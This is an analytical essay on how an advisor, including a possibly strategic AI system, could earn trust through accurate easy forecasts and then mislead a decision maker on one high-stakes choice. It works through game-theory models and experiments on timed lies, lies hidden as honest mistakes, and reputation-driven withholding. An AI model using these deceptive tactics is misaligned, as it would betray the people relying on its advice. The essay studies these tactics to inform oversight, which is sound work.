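# Building credibility on easy predictions before diverging on high-stakes advice

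## How a record of correct predictions becomes trust in advice

People who cannot check a piece of advice often judge it by the advisor's earlier predictions. An advisor with its own aims could exploit this habit by answering truthfully when its answers will soon be tested and misleading people only on the decision that matters to it. Suppose a finance ministry has used an AI system for four years to forecast monthly figures such as inflation, unemployment and tax receipts, and nearly all of its several hundred forecasts have been close. The minister now asks the system whether the country should give up its own currency and adopt a neighbour's. No later government could easily undo the step, and nobody will know its results for ten years. The system recommends going ahead and gives plausible reasons, which nobody in the ministry can confirm or refute.

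The system here is the *advisor*, which can be any person or AI system that gives forecasts and recommendations to someone who decides. The minister is the *decision maker*, who acts on the advice. A prediction *resolves* when later events show whether it was true or false. The advisor's *track record* is its past predictions and how each turned out. The *stakes* of a question are how much the decision maker gains or loses by acting on a given answer, which is a small amount for next month's inflation figure and an enormous amount for the currency.

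### Why people rely on resolved predictions

The minister could ask the system to explain itself, but she cannot judge the explanation. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls someone in her position a novice, and suggests in *Experts* (2001) that track records may be the best evidence a novice has for choosing whom to believe. He argues that a novice can check a track record without understanding the field, because some claims become easy to check with time. Almost nobody today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have information or a method that the novice lacks, and the novice can establish this without acquiring either.

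The psychologist Philip Tetlock applied the same test to political experts. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed about the basic course of the cold war. He collected predictions that could later be checked against events and found that the specialists did barely better than random guessing. Harford remarks that experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly. A resolved prediction is useful because it can be judged without relying on those justifications.

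The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*: the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. An advisor who gave 80% to something that happened and 30% to something that did not would score

(0.2² + 0.3²) / 2 = (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065.

An advisor who gives every event a 50% chance gets a Brier score of 0.25. A related property is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated advisor gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration alone is a weak test, since an advisor can pass it by announcing the long-run average every month, which tells the ministry nothing new.

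The best AI systems now have forecasting records close to those of skilled human forecasters. ForecastBench, a running test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people whom researchers selected for their proven accuracy. On its index, always answering 50% would score 50 and perfect foresight would score 100. Harford reports that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9 (a Brier score of about 0.097) and the best specialised AI systems score 68.8. The human forecasts date from 2024 and the two groups answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. A more direct contest also found little difference. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance.

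Such a record also takes little time to build. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a new entrant typically has at least 225 resolved questions about ten days after submission. These questions come from templates filled with data series, including economic and financial ones. The institute thinks they may favour machines, which are good at looking up data and working out base rates.

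It is less certain whether decision makers will act on these records. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) argues that if AI speeds up technological change, people may need AI advice just to follow events, and those who rely on it more may gain outsized influence. One of its examples is the head of an AI company asking whether to pause development after ambiguous warnings from the safety team. By contrast, *bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay by someone who is paid to think about the future for decision makers, describes institutions that mostly ignore forecasters, and notes that Downing Street set up a forecasting operation and then disbanded it. One common explanation the essay lists is that average past performance means little to a person making a single high-stakes choice. That reluctance makes some sense, for two separate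 reasons.

### Lack of ability and contrary motive

The simpler worry is that the advisor is good at monthly figures and bad at currencies. Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a hit rate means nothing until one knows how hard the questions were, since anybody can score 100% on whether the sun will rise. Monthly statistics are harder than that, but many of them move slowly, so a system could earn a fair part of the ministry's admiration by repeating last month's number. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, with 169 experts and superforecasters. It reports that on the 38 questions that had resolved, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicts no change, partly because so many of the quantities hardly moved.

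A model could also get its accuracy by copying market prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in making this point, but a model that restates the market price will still score well wherever there is a good market. It can't do this when predicting the effect of a currency union that has not happened, because no market exists for that.

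The minister's question is harder than an ordinary forecasting question, and it is also a different kind of question. She wants to know whether to do something, which means comparing two futures when only one will occur. The closest a forecaster can come to answering is to give her two conditional forecasts, one of growth if the country joins and one of growth if it stays out. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Nobody has yet measured well how much they have improved since. Even accurate forecasts could mislead her. If governments tend to join when their economies are already failing, a forecast of poor growth after joining would be correct but would give her little information about the effect of joining.

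In the 2022 tournament, people's short-run accuracy had a correlation close to zero with their estimates of catastrophe by 2100. The best short-run forecasters therefore did not share a distinctive view of the long run that a decision maker could have adopted. The result is only weak evidence that skill over months doesn't carry over to judgement over decades, because the questions about 2100 have not resolved and the accurate forecasters may still turn out to be right more often.

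Even an advisor that knows the right answer may have a reason to give a different one. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, hold that a reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent, and that either quality can vary with the topic and the circumstances. Their example is Joan, whom one can generally trust on Japanese prints, "but less so when she is selling one herself". She knows just as much about prints when she is selling one, but her record of sound opinions on other people's prints doesn't show whether she will be honest about her own.

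Goldman likewise treats an expert's interests as a source of evidence separate from the track record. He cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. Bias need not explain the whole gap, because companies may have chosen to fund studies of the more promising drugs. But it is not plausible that the gap arose because company-funded researchers knew less about cancer.

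For an AI system, the contrary motive could be its own or someone else's. Harford finds it "not wholly reassuring" that the most powerful companies control these systems, and Alexander lists companies, governments and training data as possible sources of slant. Alexander also writes that AI forecasters are not after the user's money and that people don't need to treat them as adversaries. AI researchers disagree about that assumption.

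It matters whether the minister's advisor lacks ability or has a contrary motive. Lack of ability causes errors in either direction, and these become less common as the advisor improves. A contrary motive pushes the advice consistently in one direction, and greater ability makes the advisor better at misleading the minister. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a decision maker who overlooks this difference. She treats each recommendation as the truth plus random error and averages it with her own prior estimate, giving the advisor more weight the more precise she believes it to be. But the advisor may be steering her towards a target of its own.

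In the simplest version of their model, there is no second source of advice. Suppose the minister expects no gain from the currency union and gives the system's estimate the same weight as her own. To make her believe in a gain of 4% of national income, the system has to report 8%. Once a good record has persuaded her to give its estimate nine times the weight of her own, it only has to report about 4.4%. Trust therefore reduces the exaggeration needed, and presumably makes it harder to notice.

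### What fifty easy questions can establish

An *honest advisor* reports what it believes, whatever the stakes, while a *strategic advisor* reports truthfully only when doing so serves its own aims. Suppose the ministry initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is honest and able, a 10% chance that it is strategic and able, and a 40% chance that it is unable, meaning that it forecasts poorly. The system's *reputation* is the probability the decision maker assigns to its being honest, given its record so far. Only the honest and able type counts as honest in this example, so the system's reputation begins at 50%.

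Able advisors get 95% of easy questions right and unable ones get 60%. The strategic advisor answers these questions as the honest one does, because it gains nothing from a false inflation forecast that next month's figure will disprove.

Bayes' rule says to multiply each starting probability by the chance that an advisor of that type would produce the record, and then to rescale so that the total is 100%. A right answer is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, times as likely to come from an able advisor as from an unable one. A wrong answer is 0.40/0.05, or 8, times as likely to come from an unable one. With 48 right answers and 2 wrong, the record as a whole favours ability by a factor of

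(0.95/0.60)⁴⁸ / 8² ≈ 59 million.

The unable type is all but gone. What remains is the 50% and the 10%, which rescale to 50/60 and 10/60.

| | Honest and able | Strategic and able | Unable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question resolves | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| After 9 right out of 10 | 77% | 15% | 8% |
| After 48 right out of 50 | 83% | 17% | about 0% |

The factor of 59 million is too high because it treats the fifty questions as independent. Forecasts of the same few series through four calm years provide much less evidence than fifty separate tests would. This hardly affects the conclusion, because the first ten questions already account for most of the gain in reputation, and no number of further easy questions can raise it above 83.3%.

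A good record raises the probability of the strategic type from 10% to about 17%, because it effectively rules out the unable type, whose probability is then split between the two able types in proportion to their starting probabilities. The odds of honest to strategic therefore stay at five to one. The record is very strong evidence of ability, but it doesn't help the ministry distinguish the honest type from the strategic one. If the ministry had started with 30% on each able type, the same 48 right answers would have left it at fifty-fifty. To judge which able type it is dealing with, the ministry needs other evidence, such as how the developers trained the system or who stands to gain from its advice.

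Suppose a minister asks a system with this record the currency question, as a plain yes or no, and the strategic type reverses whatever it believes on this one question. If an able advisor's belief is still right 95% of the time, the advice is right with probability 0.833 × 0.95 + 0.167 × 0.05, or 80%. If ability falls to 70% because the question is so hard, but nobody lies, the probability is 70%. With both problems, it is about 63%. A minister who relied on the record alone would have expected 95%.

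The *deceptive tactic* is to tell the truth on every question before the most important one, and then lie on that one. The example assumes that a strategic advisor would use this tactic. In fact, the advisor's choice depends on what the decision maker expects, so game theorists look for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy and the beliefs fit what people observe. The classic treatment is Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), which *The Confidence Game* (2026) cites in its work on delegation to AI.

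A resolved question changes the odds that an advisor is honest rather than strategic only if the two types would probably have answered it differently. If the ministry could find a question that an honest advisor gets right 95% of the time and a strategic one only 50%, one correct answer would raise the odds from 5 to 1 to 9.5 to 1, and the advisor's reputation from 83% to about 90%. That is a larger gain than the last forty easy questions produced together. The value of a record therefore depends heavily on its *question mix*, the make-up of the record by difficulty, subject, time to resolution and stakes. One possible remedy is *stakes matching*, building the record from questions whose stakes are close to those of the decision to come. But a strategic advisor also considers its record when choosing answers, and it will be truthful wherever that serves it best, so matching the stakes may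 not be enough to make the two types answer differently.

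## When a strategic advisor stops telling the truth

A strategic advisor that wants people to believe it later has a reason to tell the truth now, but at some point that reason runs out. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied when this happens. In his models, one party must decide whether to trust an advisor whose motives are uncertain, and no contract binds them. The advisor becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. In some situations, it then benefits from using its reputation to deceive.

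### Friends and enemies

The advisor in Sobel's game is one of two types. *Honestly Dishonest*, a later paper on repeated advice, describes them as a "friend", whose preferences match the decision maker's, and an "enemy", whose preferences are opposed to hers. The two sides meet a fixed number of times. Each time, the advisor sees a fact that the decision maker can't see and sends her a true or false message about it. She acts, then learns whether the message was true. Economists call such messages cheap talk because the advisor gives up nothing by sending one and isn't bound by it, so a message can matter only by changing what the decision maker believes.

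Morris (2001) points out in *Political Correctness* that Sobel assumed the friend tells the truth, so only the enemy is a strategic advisor. The enemy is also an extreme case, because it gains when the decision maker loses. Few real advisors are that hostile, and a milder conflict of interest can lead to quite different behaviour.

An enemy advisor would gain nothing by never lying, but if it lied at every opportunity, it would lose its audience after the first question. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, paraphrase Sobel as saying that the enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend to increase its future opportunities, and that the partnership lasts until someone exploits it for gain.

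Enemies will not all use the deceptive tactic and save their one lie for the last, most important decision unless it matters much more than the others. If they all did, a decision maker who expected this would believe everything she heard before that decision, since even enemies would tell the truth until then, and she would discount the advice on the decision itself. Because an early lie would then be unusually effective and a late one less effective, some enemies would do better to lie early. The equilibrium has to balance the incentives to lie early and to lie late, and it often does so by making the enemy unpredictable.

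The decision maker uses Bayes' rule to update the advisor's reputation, which is her probability that the advisor is a friend. A friend always tells the truth, and an enemy sometimes does. Let u be her overall probability that the next message is true. If the message is true, she divides the reputation by u, so a reputation of 60% rises to 0.6/0.8, or 75%, when u is 80%. If the message is false, the reputation drops to zero, since friends never lie.

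### A game with two questions

The simplest version that involves a trade-off has two questions. For each question, the state of the world is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The advisor knows the state and announces 0 or 1. The decision maker then picks a number a between 0 and 1, and her loss is the squared difference between a and the state, so she does best by choosing her own probability that the state is 1. The advisor is either a friend or an enemy who wants her total loss to be as large as possible, and she starts with a 60% probability that it is a friend. The first decision has a weight of 1 and the second has a weight of W, and both sides know these weights.

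If the enemy lies on the first question, the decision maker knows it is an enemy when she reaches the second. If it then lied more than half the time, she could do the opposite of what it announced, and if it lied less than half the time, she could follow it. So it lies exactly half the time, and she ignores it and chooses a = 1/2, which gives her a loss of 1/4 in either state. A caught enemy therefore gets W/4 from the second question.

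If the enemy tells the truth on the first question and reaches the second with a reputation p above one half, it lies, because it no longer needs its reputation. The decision maker gives the announced state a probability of p, the chance that her advisor is a friend. If the announcement is 1, she chooses a = p. The true state is 0, so she loses p² and the enemy gains Wp².

The first question can be solved in the same way. She believes the announcement with probability u, so a lie costs her u² and the truth costs her (1 − u)². After a true answer the reputation is 0.6/u. The enemy's totals are

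lie first: u² + W/4

tell the truth first, then lie: (1 − u)² + W(0.6/u)².

If the enemy sometimes does one and sometimes the other, the two must be equal. Since u² − (1 − u)² is 2u − 1, this gives

2u − 1 = W[(0.6/u)² − 1/4].

The left side is what the enemy gains immediately by lying instead of telling the truth, and the right side is what it loses later by getting caught. As u rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so only one value of u can make them equal. That value determines the enemy's rate of truth-telling, because u is 0.6 plus 0.4 times that rate.

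With W = 1, the solution is u ≈ 0.721. Both sides then equal about 0.442, and the enemy tells the truth on the first question with probability (0.721 − 0.6)/0.4, or 30%. With W = 5, u is about 0.926, both sides equal about 0.851, and the probability is 81%. The enemy always tells the truth on the first question once the right side exceeds the left even at u = 1, which requires 0.11W > 1, or W above about 9.1. When W is below about 0.27, the second question is worth so little that the enemy always lies on the first.

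| Weight of the second decision (W) | Enemy tells the truth first | Reputation after a true first answer | Expected loss on the first decision | Expected loss on the second, per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 100% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 30% | 83% | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 81% | 65% | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 100% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |

Without advice, she would lose 0.25 per unit of weight on each decision. When W is 10, she does almost no better on the second decision after a perfect first answer than she would without an advisor, because both types of advisor would have given that answer.

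With equal stakes the enemy still lies, but often earlier. In every row of the table, it lies on the second question if it has not lied already. Out of a hundred enemies, about seventy lie on the first question when the two decisions matter equally, and none do when the second matters ten times as much. An early lie is useful to the decision maker because she sees it before she has to act again. It also does little harm if the first decision is small compared with the worst the enemy could have done later. But if she makes the stakes equal by raising the first decision to the level of the second, an early lie hurts her as much as a late one would have. With both decisions at weight 10, her expected loss on the second falls from 2.4 to 1.7, while her expected loss on the first rises from nothing to 2.0. That is reasonable if she had to make the first decision anyway, but not if she took it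 on only as a test.

The more the decision maker trusts the advisor at the start, the less important the later decision has to be for an enemy to tell the truth first. For a starting reputation λ above one half, the enemy always does so once W exceeds 1/(λ² − 1/4). This threshold is 9.1 at a reputation of 60% and about 1.8 at 90%. The finance ministry's system had a reputation of 83% after its fifty easy questions. If its strategic type were an enemy in Sobel's sense, it would answer one more question truthfully whenever the decision after that was at least 2.3 times as important.

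Suspicion has the reverse effect. At a starting reputation of 40%, the enemy lies on the first question at least a third of the time, however large W is. It gains from telling the truth only if a true answer raises its reputation above 50%, and a true answer can do that only if enemies often lie on that question.

### Longer records

Extra questions before the important one make waiting more expensive for the enemy. While it tells the truth and the decision maker believes it, she loses nothing and it gains nothing. If she had caught it, she would ignore its advice and lose 1/4 on each remaining small question. Each extra question therefore adds 1/4 to the price of keeping up the pretence. With K small questions of weight 1 and a starting reputation of 60%, the enemy can tell the truth on all of them in equilibrium only if

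0.11W ≥ 1 + (K − 1)/4.

For one small question, this is again 9.1. For fifty, the last decision has to weigh about 120 times as much as each small question. A long record therefore offers some protection when the small questions matter, but little when they are monthly statistics and the last decision is whether to abolish the currency, which probably weighs far more than 120 times as much as each statistic.

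This protection also depends on the enemy disliking giving good advice. An advisor with its own aim on one subject may not mind being helpful on others, and may even enjoy the position that helpfulness brings. Salonen and Wiberg analyze such a game about political appointments. In each of five periods, a board can appoint a safe candidate, worth 0.5 to it, or a more effective one whose politics it is unsure of. The effective candidate is worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if he follows the opposite one. The board initially believes there is a one in three chance that he shares its preference.

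A candidate who does not share the board's view gets 3 in a period when the board appoints him and he follows his own policy, and 2 when it appoints him and he follows the board's. If the board passes him over, he gets 1 from following his own policy. In the equilibrium that Salonen and Wiberg construct, the board appoints the candidate in each of the first four periods. He follows the board's policy for the first three, whatever his real views. In the fourth, a candidate with the opposite views follows it with probability one half, and in the fifth he follows his own.

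The fourth period shows why he hesitates, since he expects a total of 4 from either policy. If he follows his own, he gets 3, then 1 after the board drops him. If he follows the board's, he gets 2, and the board's estimate of the probability that he shares its views rises to one half. The board is then indifferent between the candidates and picks him half the time, which gives him an average of 2 in the last period.

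All five periods count equally, yet a candidate with the wrong politics is indistinguishable from one with the right politics for three of them. In Sobel's game with two equal decisions, 70% of enemies lied at once. The results differ because the candidate earns 2 by holding the post and behaving well, which is more than he gets if he is passed over. Salonen and Wiberg say that other equilibria exist, because they had to choose some of the board's beliefs after unexpected moves. Still, an advisor that benefits from being consulted can make even an equal-stakes record uninformative until near the end. For the ministry, such an advisor seems a better model of a strategic system than an outright enemy.

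The board is better off not knowing that the candidate opposes it. It expects about 4.2 over the five periods, compared with 2.5 if it knew and appointed the safe candidate throughout. The same may be true of a decision maker who gets years of good advice on small matters from an enemy, depending on how much is at stake in the last decision.

### When the end and the stakes are uncertain

The two-question example assumes that the enemy knows which question comes last, can see how much each one matters, and is caught whenever it lies. It also assumes that the decision maker works through the enemy's reasoning, which people often fail to do in laboratory versions of the game.

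The end date is the easiest of these assumptions to relax. If the second question arrives only with some probability, the enemy multiplies W by that probability. A decision of weight 10 that has an even chance of never happening counts as 5, and the rate of early truth-telling falls from 100% to 81%. *Dynamic Deception* (Anderson and Smith, 2013) uses the same idea in a model without fixed periods. In one example, an army is preparing an invasion that will begin whenever the weather allows. The chance that the weather clears at any moment affects the army's plans exactly as an interest rate would, making later advantages worth less than present ones. So a decision maker who might end the relationship at any time gives a strategic advisor a reason to lie sooner.

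Uncertainty about the size of future decisions has much less effect. The enemy's gain from the second question is proportional to its weight, W, so before that question arrives only the average of W matters. Suppose the second decision's weight has a 90% chance of being 1 and a 10% chance of being 41. The average is 5, so the enemy tells the truth on the first question 81% of the time, as it would if the weight were certain to be 5. A small chance of a very large decision is enough to give the enemy a reason to tell the truth early, provided it recognises that decision when it arrives.

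The enemy's behaviour therefore depends on whether it can recognise the high-stakes question. Suppose one of the two questions has a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 5, and the enemy learns which was which only after answering both. Each has an expected weight of 3, so the enemy behaves as it does with equal stakes and answers the first question truthfully 30% of the time. If it knew that the larger question came second, the figure would be 81%, and if it knew that the larger came first, it would lie on the first question. Hiding the stakes has the same effect as equalising them, and the decision maker doesn't have to make any small decision larger. But the content of a question often reveals its stakes. For example, it is hard to make a question about whether a country should abandon its currency look like a request for next month's inflation rate.

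The advisor's stakes may also differ from the decision maker's. In the earlier example with two decisions of weight 1, suppose the enemy is equally likely to not care at all about the first question or to care twice as much as before, and the decision maker can't tell which. The enemy will tell the truth when it doesn't care, since that preserves its reputation and sacrifices nothing, and will always lie when it does. The decision maker then expects a true first answer with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%.

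The enemy now lies on the first question 50% of the time instead of 70%, and its lies are more effective because she thinks they are 80% likely to be true, up from 72%. A true answer now raises the advisor's reputation from 60% to only 75%, instead of 83%. If she can't see how an advisor's temptation to lie varies, the advisor can build its record on questions where it has nothing to gain by lying. To judge that record, she would need to know which answers the advisor had a reason to falsify, and the size of her own stakes may be a poor guide to that.

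### Lies that pass for mistakes

In the examples so far, one false answer proves that the advisor is an enemy, but real advisors also make honest mistakes. In *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque extend Sobel's model to people who have imperfect private information about an asset and whose announcements move its price. Because honest announcements can also turn out wrong, the public struggles to learn who is honest, and an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without anyone ever fully finding out. Benabou and Laroque conclude that when truthfulness is hard to verify, restrictions on trading by insiders may be needed to keep prices informative. These restrictions reduce what an advisor can gain from a false announcement, so they don't rely on the public to detect it.

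Suppose that the advisor's private information in the two-question game is noisy, so that it is right 90% of the time instead of always. The friend reports what it sees, and the enemy either reports what it sees or reverses it. The reasoning is the same as before, except that a wrong answer no longer sends the advisor's reputation to zero. With equal weights, the enemy now reports truthfully on the first question about 20% of the time, down from 30%. With W = 5, it does so about 72% of the time, down from 81%, and a wrong first answer cuts the advisor's reputation from 60% to about 32%.

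There is also no longer any value of W at which the enemy always answers the first question honestly. If it did, both types would make mistakes at the same rate, and the decision maker would learn nothing about the advisor's type from a wrong answer. The enemy would then lie on the first question, since it could do so without hurting its reputation. So the enemy sometimes lies on the first question whatever the stakes, but it rarely does when the second decision is large. At W = 20, it lies on about 3% of first questions. This barely helps the decision maker, because the lies are so rare that a wrong answer is much more likely to be an honest mistake.

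An enemy's behaviour also changes with its current reputation. Morris finds in a related model that the untrustworthy advisor lies most when its reputation is very low or very high, because the decision maker is then nearly certain about the advisor and one more answer will hardly change her opinion. The advisor builds its reputation in between, where a single answer can change her opinion most. An advisor with an excellent reputation can lie occasionally because noise leads her to attribute the lie to bad luck. If every lie were certain to be exposed, an advisor with a high reputation would also have the most to lose by lying.

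Anderson and Smith's model does not assume that any player is honest. One player knows which of two states is true and can profit from that knowledge only by acting on it, which gradually reveals it to an opponent who sees the actions through random noise. The player's behaviour depends on the interest rate times the variance of the noise, divided by the limit on how hard the player can act at any moment. When this number is large, the player acts as if the future did not matter, since the noise hides its actions and later profits count for little. When it is small, the player holds back over a range of the opponent's beliefs. In both cases the advantage shrinks gradually, and the expected time until the truth is fully revealed is infinite.

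With enough noise, a strategic advisor may never need to tell one dramatic lie after years of honesty. It can slant its advice a little whenever this is profitable, and its record will resemble that of an honest but slightly less able advisor. Anderson and Smith also let the informed player pay to increase the noise, and give the example of Enron refusing to release balance sheets with its earnings statements. When the number above is small, the informed player has the most incentive to add noise if the opponent thinks the two states are equally likely. A forecaster partly controls how vague its forecasts are, so an advisor that prefers loosely worded predictions may be doing something similar, though it may equally just be unsure.

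### Advisors who protect a good name

Sobel assumes that the friend tells the truth. Morris finds that an advisor who wants exactly what the decision maker wants sometimes would not. His example is a social scientist who is not racist and has concluded that affirmative action is a bad remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is harmful so that she keeps her influence for later.

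In Morris's model, the biased advisor always wants a higher action, whatever the facts. Announcing 1 pushes the action up, so this advisor announces 1 more often than the well-meaning one. Suppose the advisor's information is right 75% of the time, its starting reputation is 60%, the well-meaning advisor reports what it sees, and the biased one always announces 1. An advisor who announces 1 then loses reputation even when it is right, falling to 53%, and falls to 27% when it is wrong. An advisor who announces 0 gets a reputation of 100%, right or wrong, because the biased advisor never announces 0.

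In such a setting, a track record measures something other than accuracy, and the well-meaning advisor can see this too. When its information points to 1, telling the truth leads to a better decision now, but lying would give it more influence later. With these numbers, and a biased advisor who cares equally about both periods, the well-meaning advisor does better by being honest until the second decision is about fifteen times as important as the first. Beyond that, it starts to misreport as well. Morris proves that if the second decision is important enough, the first answer conveys no information, because the decision maker expects both types of advisor to say the safe thing.

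Whether this happens depends on which bias she fears. In Sobel's game, the enemy wants her to be wrong but doesn't care in which direction, so truthful answers never look suspicious and the friend has no reason to avoid them. The problem arises when everyone knows which way a bad advisor would lean, which is likely to be common. A minister who suspects that her system is biased towards currency unions will trust it less whenever it reports good news about one, and a system whose only goal is to help her might learn to leave that news out.

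Morris identifies three effects of letting the decision maker update her trust after the first answer. She benefits if the biased advisor gives less biased advice to protect itself, or if she learns which type of advisor she has. But the well-meaning advisor may hold back what it knows, which hurts her. Any of these effects can dominate. If the first decision matters more to her than the second, the well-meaning advisor has little reason to hold back, and she gains from keeping a record. If the second matters far more, she can be worse off than if she had promised in advance to ignore how the first answer made the advisor look. The well-meaning advisor is then most tempted to say what sounds trustworthy, in the same situation where a biased advisor is most willing to wait before misleading her.

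A reputation for ability can distort advice too. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, model an expert who recommends either a safe option or a risky one. If the decision maker takes the risk, everyone sees whether it succeeds and revises their opinion of the expert. If she plays safe, nobody learns anything and the expert's reputation stays where it was. The expert recommends the risk only if its probability of success is at least

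F / (F + S + b),

where F is what the expert's standing loses from a visible failure, S is what it gains from a visible success, and b is any bonus paid for success. If a failure costs three times what a success brings and there is no bonus, the expert needs to be 75% sure. If a failure costs nine times as much, the expert needs to be 90% sure.

Lukyanov and Vlasova assume that as an expert's reputation rises, failure does more damage relative to what success gains. Under that assumption, the most respected experts are the most cautious. They recommend risks less often, and succeed more often when they do. The assumption is plausible for someone with a nearly perfect record, whose reputation can fall much further than it can rise, but it need not hold everywhere. The remedy they study is a bonus for success. In the first example, a bonus worth twice S lowers the required probability of success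 from 75% to 50%.

A decision maker who looks only at success rates would think the cautious expert has better judgment, even though some of the difference comes from the risks it declined to recommend. For the finance minister's advisor, keeping the national currency is the safe recommendation, because if the country stays out of the union, nobody will ever observe what joining would have done, and no resolved prediction will count against the advisor. An able system that cared about its record could therefore advise against joining a union it believed would probably succeed.

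## How people respond to an advisor who has always been right

The equilibria described so far assume that the decision maker works out what an enemy would do at each point and discounts the advice accordingly. Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, had students in Paris play a version of Sobel's game for money to test whether people do this. They later added more sessions, and the version they published in 2021 covers 417 subjects in 23 sessions.

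### Twenty questions, one of them important

Each game paired an advisor with a decision maker for twenty questions. Each question worked as in the two-question example, and the decision maker earned 100 points minus 100 times the squared gap between the number she picked and the truth. A human advisor earned the points the decision maker lost. After each question, the decision maker learned whether the advisor's announcement had been true. The fifth question counted five times as much as any other, and both sides knew this.

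In the standard sessions, ten students were decision makers and eight were advisors. The other two advisors were computer programs that always told the truth. The experimenters gave each human advisor nine, ten or eleven lies to use at any time during the twenty questions. The decision makers knew that 20% of advisors were honest and that the human advisors told about ten lies each, but they did not know what the human advisors were paid for. Each group played five rounds, with new random pairings each time.

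In equilibrium, nearly half of the human advisors would lie on the first question, and most of the others would lie on the second, third or fourth. Only about 14% would use the deceptive tactic, telling the truth four times and lying on the fifth. All these plans would earn the same on average.

Human advisors used the deceptive tactic 28% of the time, and it earned more points than the alternatives. Over the first five questions, advisors who used it averaged 361 points, compared with 292 for those who lied earlier.

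It worked because most decision makers did not become suspicious when they should have. In equilibrium, a decision maker who has seen only true announcements thinks there is an 8% chance that the fourth is false, but a 35% chance that the fifth is. The students' choices implied that, on average, they put the chance of a false announcement at 33% on the first question and about 29% on the fifth. By the fifth question, the human advisors who were about to lie slightly outnumbered the honest machines, so about half of the announcements that followed four true ones were lies.

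The students trusted advisors too much only on the fifth question, where mistakes cost five times as much. On the small questions, they trusted advisors with clean records less than they should have. After seeing an advisor lie, they mostly ignored that advisor, which is the best response in theory.

The average also combines two kinds of player. In 212 cases in the standard sessions, a decision maker reached the fifth question without having seen a lie. In 57% of these cases, her trust grew steadily through the fifth question. In 24%, it grew through the fourth question, but she became cautious on the fifth. The cautious players had expected earnings of 695 points over the first five questions, and the trusting players 615. As Ettinger and Jehiel point out, a player who ignored the advisor and always chose 1/2 would have been certain to earn 675, which is 60 points more than the trusting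 players' expected earnings.

Four true announcements ruled out about 70% of the human advisors and raised the probability of facing an honest machine from 20% to a little under half. The trusting players mistakenly thought it had risen much further.

### Coarse reasoning

Ettinger and Jehiel explain this mistake by supposing that many players, whom they call coarse, ignore how behaviour depends on history. A coarse decision maker knows that human advisors lie half the time overall, and she assumes that this rate applies to every question, whatever has happened before. Since a machine always tells the truth, each true announcement doubles the odds that she is facing a machine. The odds start at one to four and reach four to one after four true announcements. By the fifth question she is 80% sure that her advisor is a machine, and she sees only a 10% chance of a lie.

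The table gives the probability that a decision maker who has not yet seen a lie assigns to the next announcement being false. The sophisticated player in the last row knows that most other players are coarse. On the first four questions she still chooses the same numbers a coarse player would, so that the advisor can't tell that she will be cautious on the fifth.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 |
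|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 39% | 31% | 20% | 8% | 35% |
| Coarse decision maker | 40% | 33% | 25% | 17% | 10% |
| Sophisticated decision maker among coarse players | 30% | 21% | 14% | 8% | 50% |

The coarse decision maker's information is accurate, since human advisors did lie about half the time overall. Her mistake is treating this average over twenty questions as a constant rate, even though an enemy has good reason to lie less before the important question and more on it.

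An advisor facing a coarse decision maker should use the deceptive tactic, which yields a total of 441 points, compared with 236 for lying immediately. Over the first four questions, the advisor gets about 36 points by telling the truth and 111 by lying on the first. But on the fifth question, it gets 405 points from a decision maker who trusts it and 125 from one who has already caught it lying.

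Advisors can be coarse too, meaning they do not see that their announcements affect how much the decision maker will trust them later. A coarse advisor has no reason to time its lies, so it tells them at random. It will produce the deceptive tactic by accident once in 32 games.

Ettinger and Jehiel find that their results fit a population of about three quarters coarse players and one quarter sophisticated ones. They chose the one quarter to match the advisors' behaviour, since adding the coarse advisors who deceive by accident brings the total to about 27%. The model's fit to how often advisors deceive is therefore not evidence for it. Better evidence is that the same share roughly matches the 24% of decision makers who became cautious. The model also predicts that deceivers will earn 371 points, close to the 361 they earned. It does worse on the advisors who lied earlier, predicting about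 236 points when they earned 292. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that decision makers who had caught a liar often tried to outguess it, as in rock-paper-scissors, when choosing 1/2 would have been safer.

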